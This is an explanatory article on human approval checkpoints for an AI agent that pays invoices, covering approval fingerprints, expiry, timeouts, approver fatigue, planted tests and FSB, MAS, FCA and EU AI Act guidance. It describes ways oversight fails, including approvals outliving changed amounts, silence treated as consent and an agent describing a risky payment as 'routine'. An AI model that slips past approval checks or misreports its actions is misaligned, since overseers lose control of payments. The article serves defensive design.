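The manager approves the €4,800 payment at 10:40. Before the software sends it, the supplier issues a revised invoice for €5,300, and the agent updates the amount. If the software stored only "invoice approved", it will send €5,300, an amount the manager never saw.

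EU payment law prevents this when bank customers authenticate online payments. Under Article 5 of the European Commission rules, the authentication code is specific to the amount and the payee, so changing either invalidates the code. The bank must also protect the information it shows the payer from tampering. Otherwise, the screen could show €480 while the code authorises a payment of €4,800.

The company can do something similar with a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the payment's details. Changing any detail almost certainly produces a different fingerprint. The software stores the fingerprint with the approval and recalculates it just before paying. With the amount now at €5,300, the two fingerprints don't match, so the manager has to decide again. The new request also lists a third trigger, because €5,300 is over the €5,000 limit.

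The fingerprint should cover the account number, the currency and the invoice number as well as the amount and the supplier's name.

Opinions differ on how much a request can change before it needs new approval. Tsipursky, in *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, would void the approval when important terms change materially. Gervais, in *What proof of human presence must mean*, would reject any changed request unless the approval explicitly allowed the change. The stricter rule suits payments better, because otherwise someone or something has to judge whether an extra €500 is material. If the amount is likely to change, as with a bill in a foreign currency, the manager can approve a payment of "up to €5,000" to a named account.

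An approver can also introduce an error. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, notes that LangChain lets people edit an action as well as approve or reject it. The manager might mean to reduce the payment to €4,300 but type €43,000, an amount that no trigger has checked. The software should apply the triggers to the edited payment and show her the final version before sending it.

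The facts behind the payment may change during the wait, even if the payment itself doesn't. LangChain advises developers to read prices, stock levels and policies again after a long wait. Before paying, the software should check whether a colleague has already paid the invoice by hand or suspended the supplier. If it simply reran every trigger, the payment would pause again each time because the account is still new. It should therefore pause only for triggers that weren't in the approved request.

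### Expiry and single use

The request and the approval need separate time limits. The manager may have until tomorrow evening to answer, but once she says yes, the software needs only a few minutes to make the payment. Tsipursky argues that a narrow permission lasting five minutes is easier to audit than one a user keeps all afternoon. If the company sends its payments in a batch at 5 p.m., a morning approval has to last until then, which makes the final check more important.

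Each approval should also work only once. Article 4 of the Commission's rules requires banks to accept an authentication code only once. OpenAI's toolkit, however, has an option that lets a person approve a tool for the rest of the run, and the approval remains in effect after the state is saved and reloaded. This saves time with a tool that looks up delivery dates, but with the payment tool, approving €4,800 this way would also approve any later payments in that run. The company should switch the option off for payments.

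It is harder to guarantee that an approval is used only once when several computers handle the answers. Khan had multiple processes answer the same pause simultaneously, as might happen if a manager double-clicks or two managers open one request. In 36 of 40 test settings, every process ran the action, and two separate machines duplicated it in all ten attempts. With ten processes, the €4,800 payment would become €48,000. Answers that arrived one after another did not cause this problem, so an ordinary test could easily miss it. In Khan's solution, the first process claims the approval in a shared database before anything runs, and the rest are refused.

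A crash can cause a double payment too, if the bank moves the money but the software stops before recording it. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) tests a system that continues after a crash only if it has saved the final result. It continued in all five trials where the crash came after that save, and in none of the five where the change had taken effect but the system hadn't saved the result. Stopping leaves the payment stuck until someone finds out what happened, but an automatic retry could pay the supplier twice. The software can check with the bank whether the payment exists, or attach a reference number that the bank accepts only once, if the bank offers this.

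### Proof that the right person answered

If the manager can approve by clicking a link in an email, the click proves only that someone had access to her mailbox. That is weak protection against invoice fraud, because the thief may already have broken into the mailbox. She should have to log in to a separate system to answer.

Gervais distinguishes three kinds of evidence, showing that a person was present, that it was the right person, and that this person agreed to the action. WebAuthn, a web standard for logging in with security keys and fingerprints, can check whether someone touched a device and separately verify the user with a PIN or fingerprint. Neither check shows what the person agreed to, so the company still has to keep a record of the request as the manager saw it.

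Tempo asks its reviewers for a fingerprint tap on each code change, so a stolen password is not enough to approve one. IETF's *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), an individual's draft submitted to the internet standards body, argues that existing digital tokens don't prove that a named person approved one exact action in advance. Some identify the program making a request, for example, and others confirm that an event took place. The draft promotes its own form of receipt and is not an agreed standard, but it describes the same gap as Gervais.

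### What the approval request contains

*AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, recommends that an approval request include the action, the agent's reasoning, the likely impact and the task history. Tsipursky adds the recipient, the exact change and the consequences, along with a way to refuse, ask a question or pass the decision on. Gervais wants the critical details to come from the same data the software will use to carry out the action. An agent might describe the €4,800 payment as "routine", while the data would show the new account number.

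For the invoice, the request could look like this:

| Field | What the manager sees |
|---|---|
| Request | Number 2291, version 1, sent Tuesday at 10:02 |
| Action | Pay €4,800.00 by instant transfer |
| Payee | A supplier the company has used for three years |
| Account on this invoice | Ends in 4417, never paid before |
| Account on file | Ends in 0926, paid last month |
| Triggers | New account; irreversible transfer |
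| Checked | The amount matches the order, and the bank reports that the name matches the account |
| Not checked | Nobody has confirmed the new account with the supplier |
| Before deciding | Ring the supplier on the number on file and ask it to read out its account number |
| If approved | The money leaves within seconds, and a thief would be unlikely to return it |
| If delayed | The supplier's credit for early payment falls from €96 to €72 tomorrow |
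| Agent's confidence | 95%, which does not cover who owns the account |
| Possible answers | Approve this payment once, change it, refuse it with a reason, ask a question, or pass it to a deputy |
| If nobody answers | The request expires on Wednesday at 17:00 and the payment does not go out |

A real request should show both account numbers in full and link to the invoice and the order. The "Not checked" row keeps the manager from assuming somebody else has already phoned the supplier.

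If the approver refuses, the agent should receive her reason. OpenAI's toolkit and *Agent-First Tool API* both provide for this. The agent can use a reason such as "The supplier did not confirm this account", but a bare "rejected" may lead it to propose the same payment again. The software should keep blocking payments to that account in either case.

### When nobody answers

If the request goes unanswered, the software can keep holding the payment, cancel it, or pass the request to a deputy. Holding works for an invoice that isn't due for weeks. Cancelling is better for an action that may go out of date, such as an order at a quoted price, and the agent can propose it again later. A deputy is useful when delay would be harmful, provided the deputy has the authority to approve the payment. Once either person answers, the software must close the request for both.

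LangGraph waits indefinitely by default, whereas AWS considers it a mistake for a workflow to have no timeout, because the agent may stall. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide for developers, gives examples that send a reminder after four hours, pass the request to a manager after 24 hours, and time out after seven days. Those times may suit an expense claim, but the early-payment credit on the €4,800 invoice shrinks after one day, so the company might send a reminder after one hour and pass the request to the deputy after three.

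The software should never treat silence as approval, because the pause would then only notify people of an action without requiring their consent. A thief could also get a false invoice paid by sending it on the evening before a public holiday and waiting for the timeout.

A developer can accidentally build a system that treats silence as approval. Cloudflare's timeout example treats an empty answer as an expired request and stops with an error. Its basic example doesn't check for an empty answer and goes straight on to process the expense. If an expired wait returns an empty answer, as the timeout example implies, a system copied from the basic example would approve expenses when nobody replies. The company can check for this by letting a test request expire and confirming that no payment goes out.

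### When waiting does harm

Sometimes waiting does more harm than acting. For example, an agent that monitors an online shop's servers might detect at 3 a.m. that one of them is sending 200 customer records a minute to an unknown address. It proposes to shut the server down, which needs approval because it would close the shop. If the technician on call takes 20 minutes to wake up and answer, 4,000 records will have left the company, and nobody can get them back.

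The company can prepare for this with a fallback action, a limited step that someone with the authority has approved in advance for a specific situation. AWS recommends a safe default when reviewers are unavailable. Here, the software could immediately block the server's connection to the unknown address and wake the technician. She would then decide whether to shut the server down, restore the connection or investigate further. Unlike approval by timeout, the fallback does not carry out the action that needs her approval.

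Whether the agent should block the connection first depends on the costs. If a 20-minute block costs €500 in lost orders and a real leak would cost €20,000 in that time, blocking is worthwhile even when the agent is far from certain, as long as the chance of a real attack is above 2.5%.

A fallback should be easy to reverse and narrower than the action it stands in for. Deleting the server would stop the leak, but it would also destroy the evidence and perhaps the only copy of some data. The fallback needs a limit too, because an attacker could fake signs of a leak on every server and get the agent to disconnect the whole shop. The company could let the agent block one server at a time and require approval for any more. The block should stay in place until the technician decides, because lifting it automatically after 30 minutes would let a real leak resume while she slept.

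Gervais recommends that records distinguish a fresh human decision from an action taken under an earlier permission. For a fallback, the log should name the person who authorised it in advance and show that nobody reviewed this particular use.

The invoice agent needs a fallback less, because a late payment rarely causes serious harm. The finance manager could write a message in advance saying that the company is checking the new account, and the agent could email it to the supplier's address on file. If the supplier did not send the invoice, it will probably say so.

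## Who decides, and what regulators ask for

The approval request for the €4,800 invoice goes to the company's finance manager. The company should name her as the approver before the agent starts work. If the software sends requests to an inbox that five people share, each of them can assume that someone else will ring the supplier, and after a loss the company can't tell whose job it was to check.

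### Choosing the approver

The approver needs enough authority to refuse the payment. An assistant who has to ask his boss before upsetting a supplier can only pass the request on. The approver also needs enough information to judge the request, which for a new bank account means access to the supplier's records and phone number, but doesn't need to know how a language model works.

In its June 2026 draft *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, asks for overseers with "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene". Incentive is probably the easiest of the three to overlook. A manager whose bonus depends on paying suppliers on time has a reason to approve everything, while one who answers for fraud but never for delays has a reason to refuse. The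 FSB suggests performance measures that reward the quality of oversight decisions.

A deputy needs the same authority and access, or requests will wait until the approver returns from holiday.

The person who approves an action should have no part in requesting it. The buyer who ordered the goods often knows the most about an invoice, but he may want his supplier paid quickly, and in the worst case he takes a share of the payment. He can supply evidence, such as a delivery note, but someone else should decide.

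| Held action | Suitable approver | Who should not approve it |
|---|---|---|
| Paying a supplier's new account | The finance manager | The buyer who ordered the goods, or whoever entered the new account number |
| Deleting customer records | The manager responsible for those records | The technician who asked the agent to free disk space |
| Emailing a contract to an unknown address | The manager responsible for the contract | The employee who asked the agent to send it |
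| Raising the agent's payment limit | The finance director | Anyone whose payments the limit holds up |

### Separation of duties

Accountants have long divided the work of paying suppliers among several people. One employee adds suppliers to the company's list, another orders goods, a third confirms delivery and a fourth approves the payment. Someone else compares the bank statement with the invoices. An employee who controlled both the supplier list and the payments could invent a supplier and pay it, and one who also checked the bank statement could hide the theft.

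A developer who wants an agent to handle invoices from start to finish may give it access to all of these systems, which can undo this division without anyone deciding to. One false document can then lead the agent to add an account, match the invoice and send the money. The company can keep the division by letting the agent propose changes to a supplier's account but not make them, and by having someone check the bank statement without using the agent's records. Splitting the work between two agents helps less, since both may accept the same false document.

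It isn't always obvious who requested a payment. The finance manager told the agent to pay supplier invoices as they fall due, but that instruction doesn't make her the requester of every payment. If she forwarded the €4,800 invoice with a note to pay it today, she is the requester, and her deputy should decide. The software can enforce this by checking that the approver isn't the person who started the task.

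The FSB's draft applies similar reasoning to the agent itself, recommending that staff who did not design or develop an AI system monitor it after launch. A developer who set the triggers may be reluctant to report that those triggers hold the wrong payments for approval.

### The approver's workload

The invoice company's triggers produce 115 false holds a month. In a careful review, the approver opens the invoice and compares it with the company's records. If that takes six minutes, twice the earlier estimate, reviewing the false holds takes 11.5 hours a month.

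Suppose also that two of the month's payments are bad and that the triggers hold both. The approver gets 117 requests, about six per working day, and only about one in 58 is bad, so she may go two weeks without seeing a bad one.

At €40 an hour, each review costs €4 and the month's reviews cost €468. If the agent uses 10 cents of computing per invoice, or €100 a month, reviews account for more than 80% of the cost of running it. Halving the number of false holds would save €230 a month, compared with €50 from halving the price of the model.

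If each bad payment would lose €850, the reviews recover their €468 cost when the approver catches about 28% of bad payments. If she catches 80%, she prevents an average loss of €1,360 a month. If she catches only 13.6%, as Anthropic's paid testers did, she prevents €231, about half of what her time costs.

### What rare problems do to attention

People miss more problems when problems are rare. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task similar to searching X-ray images of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained a tool, 16% when one picture in 10 did, and 30% when one in 100 did. They also gave up sooner on each picture when tools were rare.

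The approver's rate of one in 58 is between the last two. Comparing account numbers is a different task from searching a picture, so the 30% may not apply, but she too can stop looking before she reaches the line that matters.

An approver may also trust the software when it is wrong, a tendency researchers call automation bias. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students watch instruments in a simple flight simulation, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out a problem, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid recommended a wrong action, the students who had it followed the recommendation about 65% of the time, even though instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

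An approval request is this kind of aid. If it shows that the supplier's name matches the account, the finance manager may feel that the software has already checked who owns the account, and skip the phone call.

Doctors who prescribe by computer have faced a similar stream of warnings for decades. The software warns them about allergies and dangerous drug combinations, and they can usually override the warning, much as an approver can release a held payment. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues, in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), reviewed earlier research and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts.

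A high override rate does not by itself prove carelessness. In *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (2014), Karen Nanji and colleagues examined 157,483 alerts. Clinicians overrode 52.6% of them, and the researchers judged 53% of a sample of those overrides appropriate. A sample of Claude Code users' approvals would need a similar review to show whether their 97% approval rate reflects carelessness.

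The number of reminders seems to matter too. Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received in the same patient visit. Patients who set off many reminders often have the most complicated cases, so some of the effect may come from harder visits rather than fatigue.

In Anthropic's test, the closest evidence on approving an agent's actions, people also stopped fewer dangerous commands as the prompts mounted up. None of these studies covered finance staff approving payments. But they did cover people checking pictures, flight instruments, prescriptions and programming commands, and these tasks have little in common except a long run of mostly harmless cases. Approving payments is also that kind of work, so it is unlikely to be an exception.

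### When two approvers are worth the cost

A second approver seems an obvious remedy. The extra review is worthwhile when

p × m × s × a > c

where *a* is the amount, *p* is the chance that a held payment is bad, *m* is the share of bad payments that the first approver misses, *s* is the share of those that the second approver catches, and *c* is the cost of the second review.

If one payment in 58 is bad, the first approver misses 20% of the bad ones, and the second catches half of those, a €4 second review pays for itself on payments above about €2,300. If the second approver catches only a tenth of what the first missed, the threshold rises to about €11,700. The lower catch rate is quite plausible, because two people who read the same request are likely to overlook the same thing.

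*Automation Bias and Errors: Are Crews Better Than Individuals?* (Skitka, Mosier, Burdick and Rosenblatt, 2000) found that two people working together were as likely as one person alone to miss problems that an automated aid had not flagged, and as likely to follow its wrong advice. Each approver may also be less careful because of the other. If the first catches 70% of problems instead of 80% because she knows someone will check after her, and the second catches a third of the rest, together they catch 80%, the same share the first would have caught alone.

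Requiring two approvers protects against a dishonest employee or a stolen password, which a single approver cannot do, however attentive. It is therefore most useful for changes to suppliers' bank details, changes to the agent's own limits, and payments large enough to endanger the company. The FSB's draft mentions dual authorisation for transactions above a certain value.

The two people should also check different things. One can phone the supplier while the other confirms with the buyer that the goods arrived. For the €4,800 invoice, one person who makes the phone call will probably do better than two who only read the request and click approve.

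### Fewer and better requests

Marilyn Paterno and colleagues (2009) compared two hospitals whose software used the same information about drug interactions. One hospital's software sorted alerts by severity, while the other's showed them all alike. Clinicians accepted 29% of moderately severe alerts at the hospital with severity levels and 10% at the other. They accepted 100% and 34% of the most severe alerts, respectively, but the first hospital's software did not let them override those alerts, so the 100% is little evidence of how much attention they paid. The two hospitals may also have differed in other ways.

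Better triggers would save the invoice company's approver time and raise the share of requests that involve bad payments. If the company could cut false holds from 115 to 30 a month and still hold both bad payments, the approver would have 32 requests a month, or 3.2 hours of work, and one in 16 would be for a bad payment.

It can also stop asking about actions it could have foreseen. Suppose 80 of the 115 false holds concern predictable payments, such as a large quarterly rent or a bill from a supplier whose new account somebody has already confirmed. The finance manager could approve a weekly list of these payments, with the payee, account and amount of each. At half an hour a week, the lists take about two hours a month. The other 35 false holds take three and a half, for a total of about 5.5 hours, less than half of the original 11.5.

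Claude Code users reject far more of the agent's plans than of its single commands, so people may well look harder at a plan. But a plan can't cover what nobody knew when it was approved. If an invoice arrives on Wednesday with a different account number from the one on Monday's list, the plan no longer covers the payment, and the agent has to pause. The FSB's draft similarly suggests human approval for steps outside the scope people originally set for the agent.

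### Planted test cases

Airports insert images of weapons into the X-ray pictures that their screeners check, a practice called threat image projection. A company can test the person who approves payments in the same way, by planting false invoices. The approver should know that these tests happen but not when, and the payment software must block planted invoices even if she approves them.

Planting 11 bad requests a month would raise the share of bad requests from one in 58 to about one in 10, and would take a little over an hour of extra work. In the picture experiment, a similar increase in frequency roughly halved the share of tools that volunteers missed.

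The company might get some of this benefit with less disruption. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues gave volunteers short practice sessions in which targets were common and the computer told them whether they were right. The volunteers then stayed more alert during long periods when targets were rare. A finance team could spend 15 minutes a month checking a set of old and invented invoices, half of them false, and then see the answers.

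Testing also measures what share of bad payments an approver catches. Ordinary records can't show this because nobody knows about the ones she missed. A small number of tests gives only a rough estimate. If she catches 18 of 24 planted invoices in a year, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 53% to 90%. Even the low end is well above 28%, the rate below which her reviews cost more than they save, if the planted invoices are about as hard to spot as real ones.

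### How often review changes the outcome

The company should also count how often the approver refuses or changes a payment. A low rate is normal, because if two of 117 payments are bad and she catches both, the rate is only 1.7%. But if she refuses or changes nothing for three months, either the triggers are holding no bad payments or she is missing them. The company can find out which by planting bad invoices.

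The FSB's draft recommends investigating when people approve every request unchanged or constantly override an agent. The first may mean they are approving requests without checking them, and the second may mean the agent's behaviour doesn't fit the company's aims. Response times are also useful, because someone who approves a payment in four seconds can't have called the supplier first.

A company has to be careful about turning these figures into targets, because an approver with a quota of refusals will refuse honest suppliers, and one with a speed target won't make phone calls. Training also has limits. In the study of pairs, teaching people about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong advice, but no better at noticing problems the aid hadn't flagged.

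### The Financial Stability Board's practices

Financial regulators have begun to ask for escalation triggers by name. The FSB published its draft on 10 June 2026, took comments until 22 July and issued the final version on 15 October. It contains 12 practices, and the tenth concerns human oversight.

The draft distinguished several forms of oversight. A "human in the loop" approves every decision. A "human on the loop" steps in periodically or when necessary, for example when the system reports low confidence. A "human in command" sets the agent's boundaries and decides how much it may do alone. Escalation triggers fall between the first two because they hold only selected actions until a person decides.

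The draft listed steps that financial institutions take specifically for AI agents. Institutions define which actions an agent may never take and which require approval, and they may keep agents away from payment systems so that a person has to carry out each transaction. They keep an audit trail of what each agent does and watch for agents that look at more customer records than their tasks require.

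The final version is firmer about approval than the draft. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, the FSB now tells firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, and considers more intensive oversight critical in higher-risk uses. The draft listed approval for high-risk actions as one item among many, and used "triggers" to mean the conditions under which a firm should switch from one form of oversight to another.

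InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), a Greek report on the final text, adds that the level of oversight should depend on a use's importance and risk, and on how autonomous, complex and explainable the system is. The draft's tenth practice already listed these factors.

The FSB also dropped a recommendation to adapt personnel controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". It now warns that agents do not reason like people and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes a further warning that an agent's actions and capabilities can change when it gets new tools or prompts.

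A manager may reasonably give an employee more freedom after 1,000 correct payments, because the employee will be much the same person next month. An agent's record may no longer apply after its developer changes the model or adds a tool, so the company should then test the approval triggers again. A company that thought of its agent as an employee might also count it as one of two approvers, which would leave only one person making the decision.

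The FSB states that its decisions are not legally binding and that following the practices does not excuse a firm from local rules. Skadden's *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), a law firm's note on the draft, predicts that the practices will still influence how supervisors work. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round-up* (2026) describes the final text as a practical toolkit that firms can adapt and that the FSB will update. The toolkit is meant for financial institutions, so the invoice company can borrow from it but is not required to.

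### Singapore's SAFR and Britain's examples

The FSB describes when an agent should ask for human approval. A white paper from the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, proposes where to put that check. MAS published the paper, *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR), on 3 July 2026. PYMNTS's *Your Bank's AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* names eight companies that helped develop it, including HSBC, JPMorganChase, Mastercard and Visa.

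SAFR puts a checkpoint between every decision an agent makes and its execution. Fintech News Singapore describes four components. The first identifies the agent and its authority, and a repository holds the rules that apply to it. A "disposition engine" compares the proposed action with those rules, and an audit log records the result in a form that reveals tampering. For the €4,800 invoice, the engine would apply the rules on new accounts and irreversible transfers and refer the payment to a person for approval.

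The engine can let the action run, refuse it, send it to a person, or let it run and flag it for monitoring. Flagging sends an alert but does not pause the action, so it would not suit instant transfers.

A firm can have the agent submit a record to the checkpoint before each action, or install a gateway that intercepts the agent's calls to outside systems. The gateway seems safer for payments because it works even if the agent fails to submit a record, but it covers only the calls that pass through it.

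According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026), companies have applied SAFR to payments and treasury operations, wealth management and work with clients. The published summaries describe SAFR's design but don't give error rates or the number of requests people had to answer.

Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) says that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and that it does not indicate what future guidance will require. MAS's draft guidelines on managing AI risk matter more for Singapore's banks. They do set out supervisory expectations and cover AI agents, and MAS consulted on them from November 2025 to January 2026 (Ang and Samynathan, *Fintech 2026*, 2026). MAS confirmed in a parliamentary reply on 5 August that its wider work on AI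 risk includes agents.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published *AI in financial services* (2026), which collects examples of good practice and areas for improvement from its dealings with firms. It creates no new rules, and National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* explains that the regulator expects firms to apply the existing ones to AI. Good practice includes clear escalation routes, trained overseers and human oversight that is more than a formality. The FCA found that some firms had introduced AI tools before deciding who was responsible for them. When a risk appeared, staff had no clear route for escalating it, and adding one afterwards left gaps in accountability.

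### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will be binding, but only for systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, such as those that select job applicants or assess whether a person can repay a loan. Paying a company's suppliers is not on the high-risk list, so Article 14 does not cover the invoice agent.

Providers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse its decisions, and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations using such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

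Article 14 does not require a person to approve each action, and a stop button alone would not hold an instant payment for approval. The article's closest equivalent to an escalation trigger is its rule on identifying people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. Nobody may act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for police and border work.

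The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU's Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives both new dates.

### The objection to prescriptive rules

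Financial firms largely support the FSB's approach as long as it stays flexible. In its response to the draft, the Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026) asked the FSB to keep the practices proportionate and principles-based, and not to let them or the case studies become prescriptive rules. It also welcomed the FSB's recognition that failing to adopt AI carries risks. JPMorganChase likewise backed practices that focus on outcomes and vary with a system's use and impact.

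They are right that a single limit would suit few firms. A legal limit of €5,000 would hold 50 of the invoice company's 1,000 monthly payments for approval. It might hold none of a café's payments and nearly all of those made by a company that buys aircraft engines.

Before anyone objected, the FSB had said in its draft that it was not taking a prescriptive approach and that smaller firms should use only the practices relevant to them. The final text calls for triggers but, according to published accounts, lets each firm choose the figures.

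Under flexible rules, however, a firm can claim to have "appropriate oversight" without anyone being able to test the claim, and the FCA's examples show that some firms had not even settled who was responsible. A regulator could require each firm to write down what triggers an approval, name its approvers and measure how many planted cases the approvers catch, while leaving the thresholds to the firm. That would address the industry's main concern and still let a supervisor check the firm's oversight.

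### The proposal that AI should monitor AI

The FSB also accepts in its draft that people can't watch everything an agent does. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* highlights a passage on agents that take hundreds of intermediate steps and can err at any of them. Real-time human monitoring becomes less practical as banks use more agents, so another AI agent may have to help. According to the article, the FSB favours high-level command of agents over approval of their individual decisions.

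That conclusion leaves out part of the draft, which also suggests human approval for high-risk actions and large transactions. The two are compatible. An agent might take 300 steps to process a batch of invoices, but most of them are reading and comparing, and only a few reach a commit point. Software can monitor all 300 steps while a person decides whether to approve the one payment to a new account.

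The case for automated monitoring is still strong. Anthropic's classifier caught far more of the planted commands than the testers did. A monitor doesn't get tired after 50 requests, and a company can test it on thousands of planted cases in an afternoon, far more than a finance manager would agree to review.

The FSB holds that financial institutions and individuals "retain ultimate accountability" even where machines do most of the monitoring. A supplier, court or regulator can't hold an automated monitor accountable for a payment it released. If the invoice company lets a monitor release payments, it should name the person who authorised that, and give her the monitor's test results and the power to switch it off.
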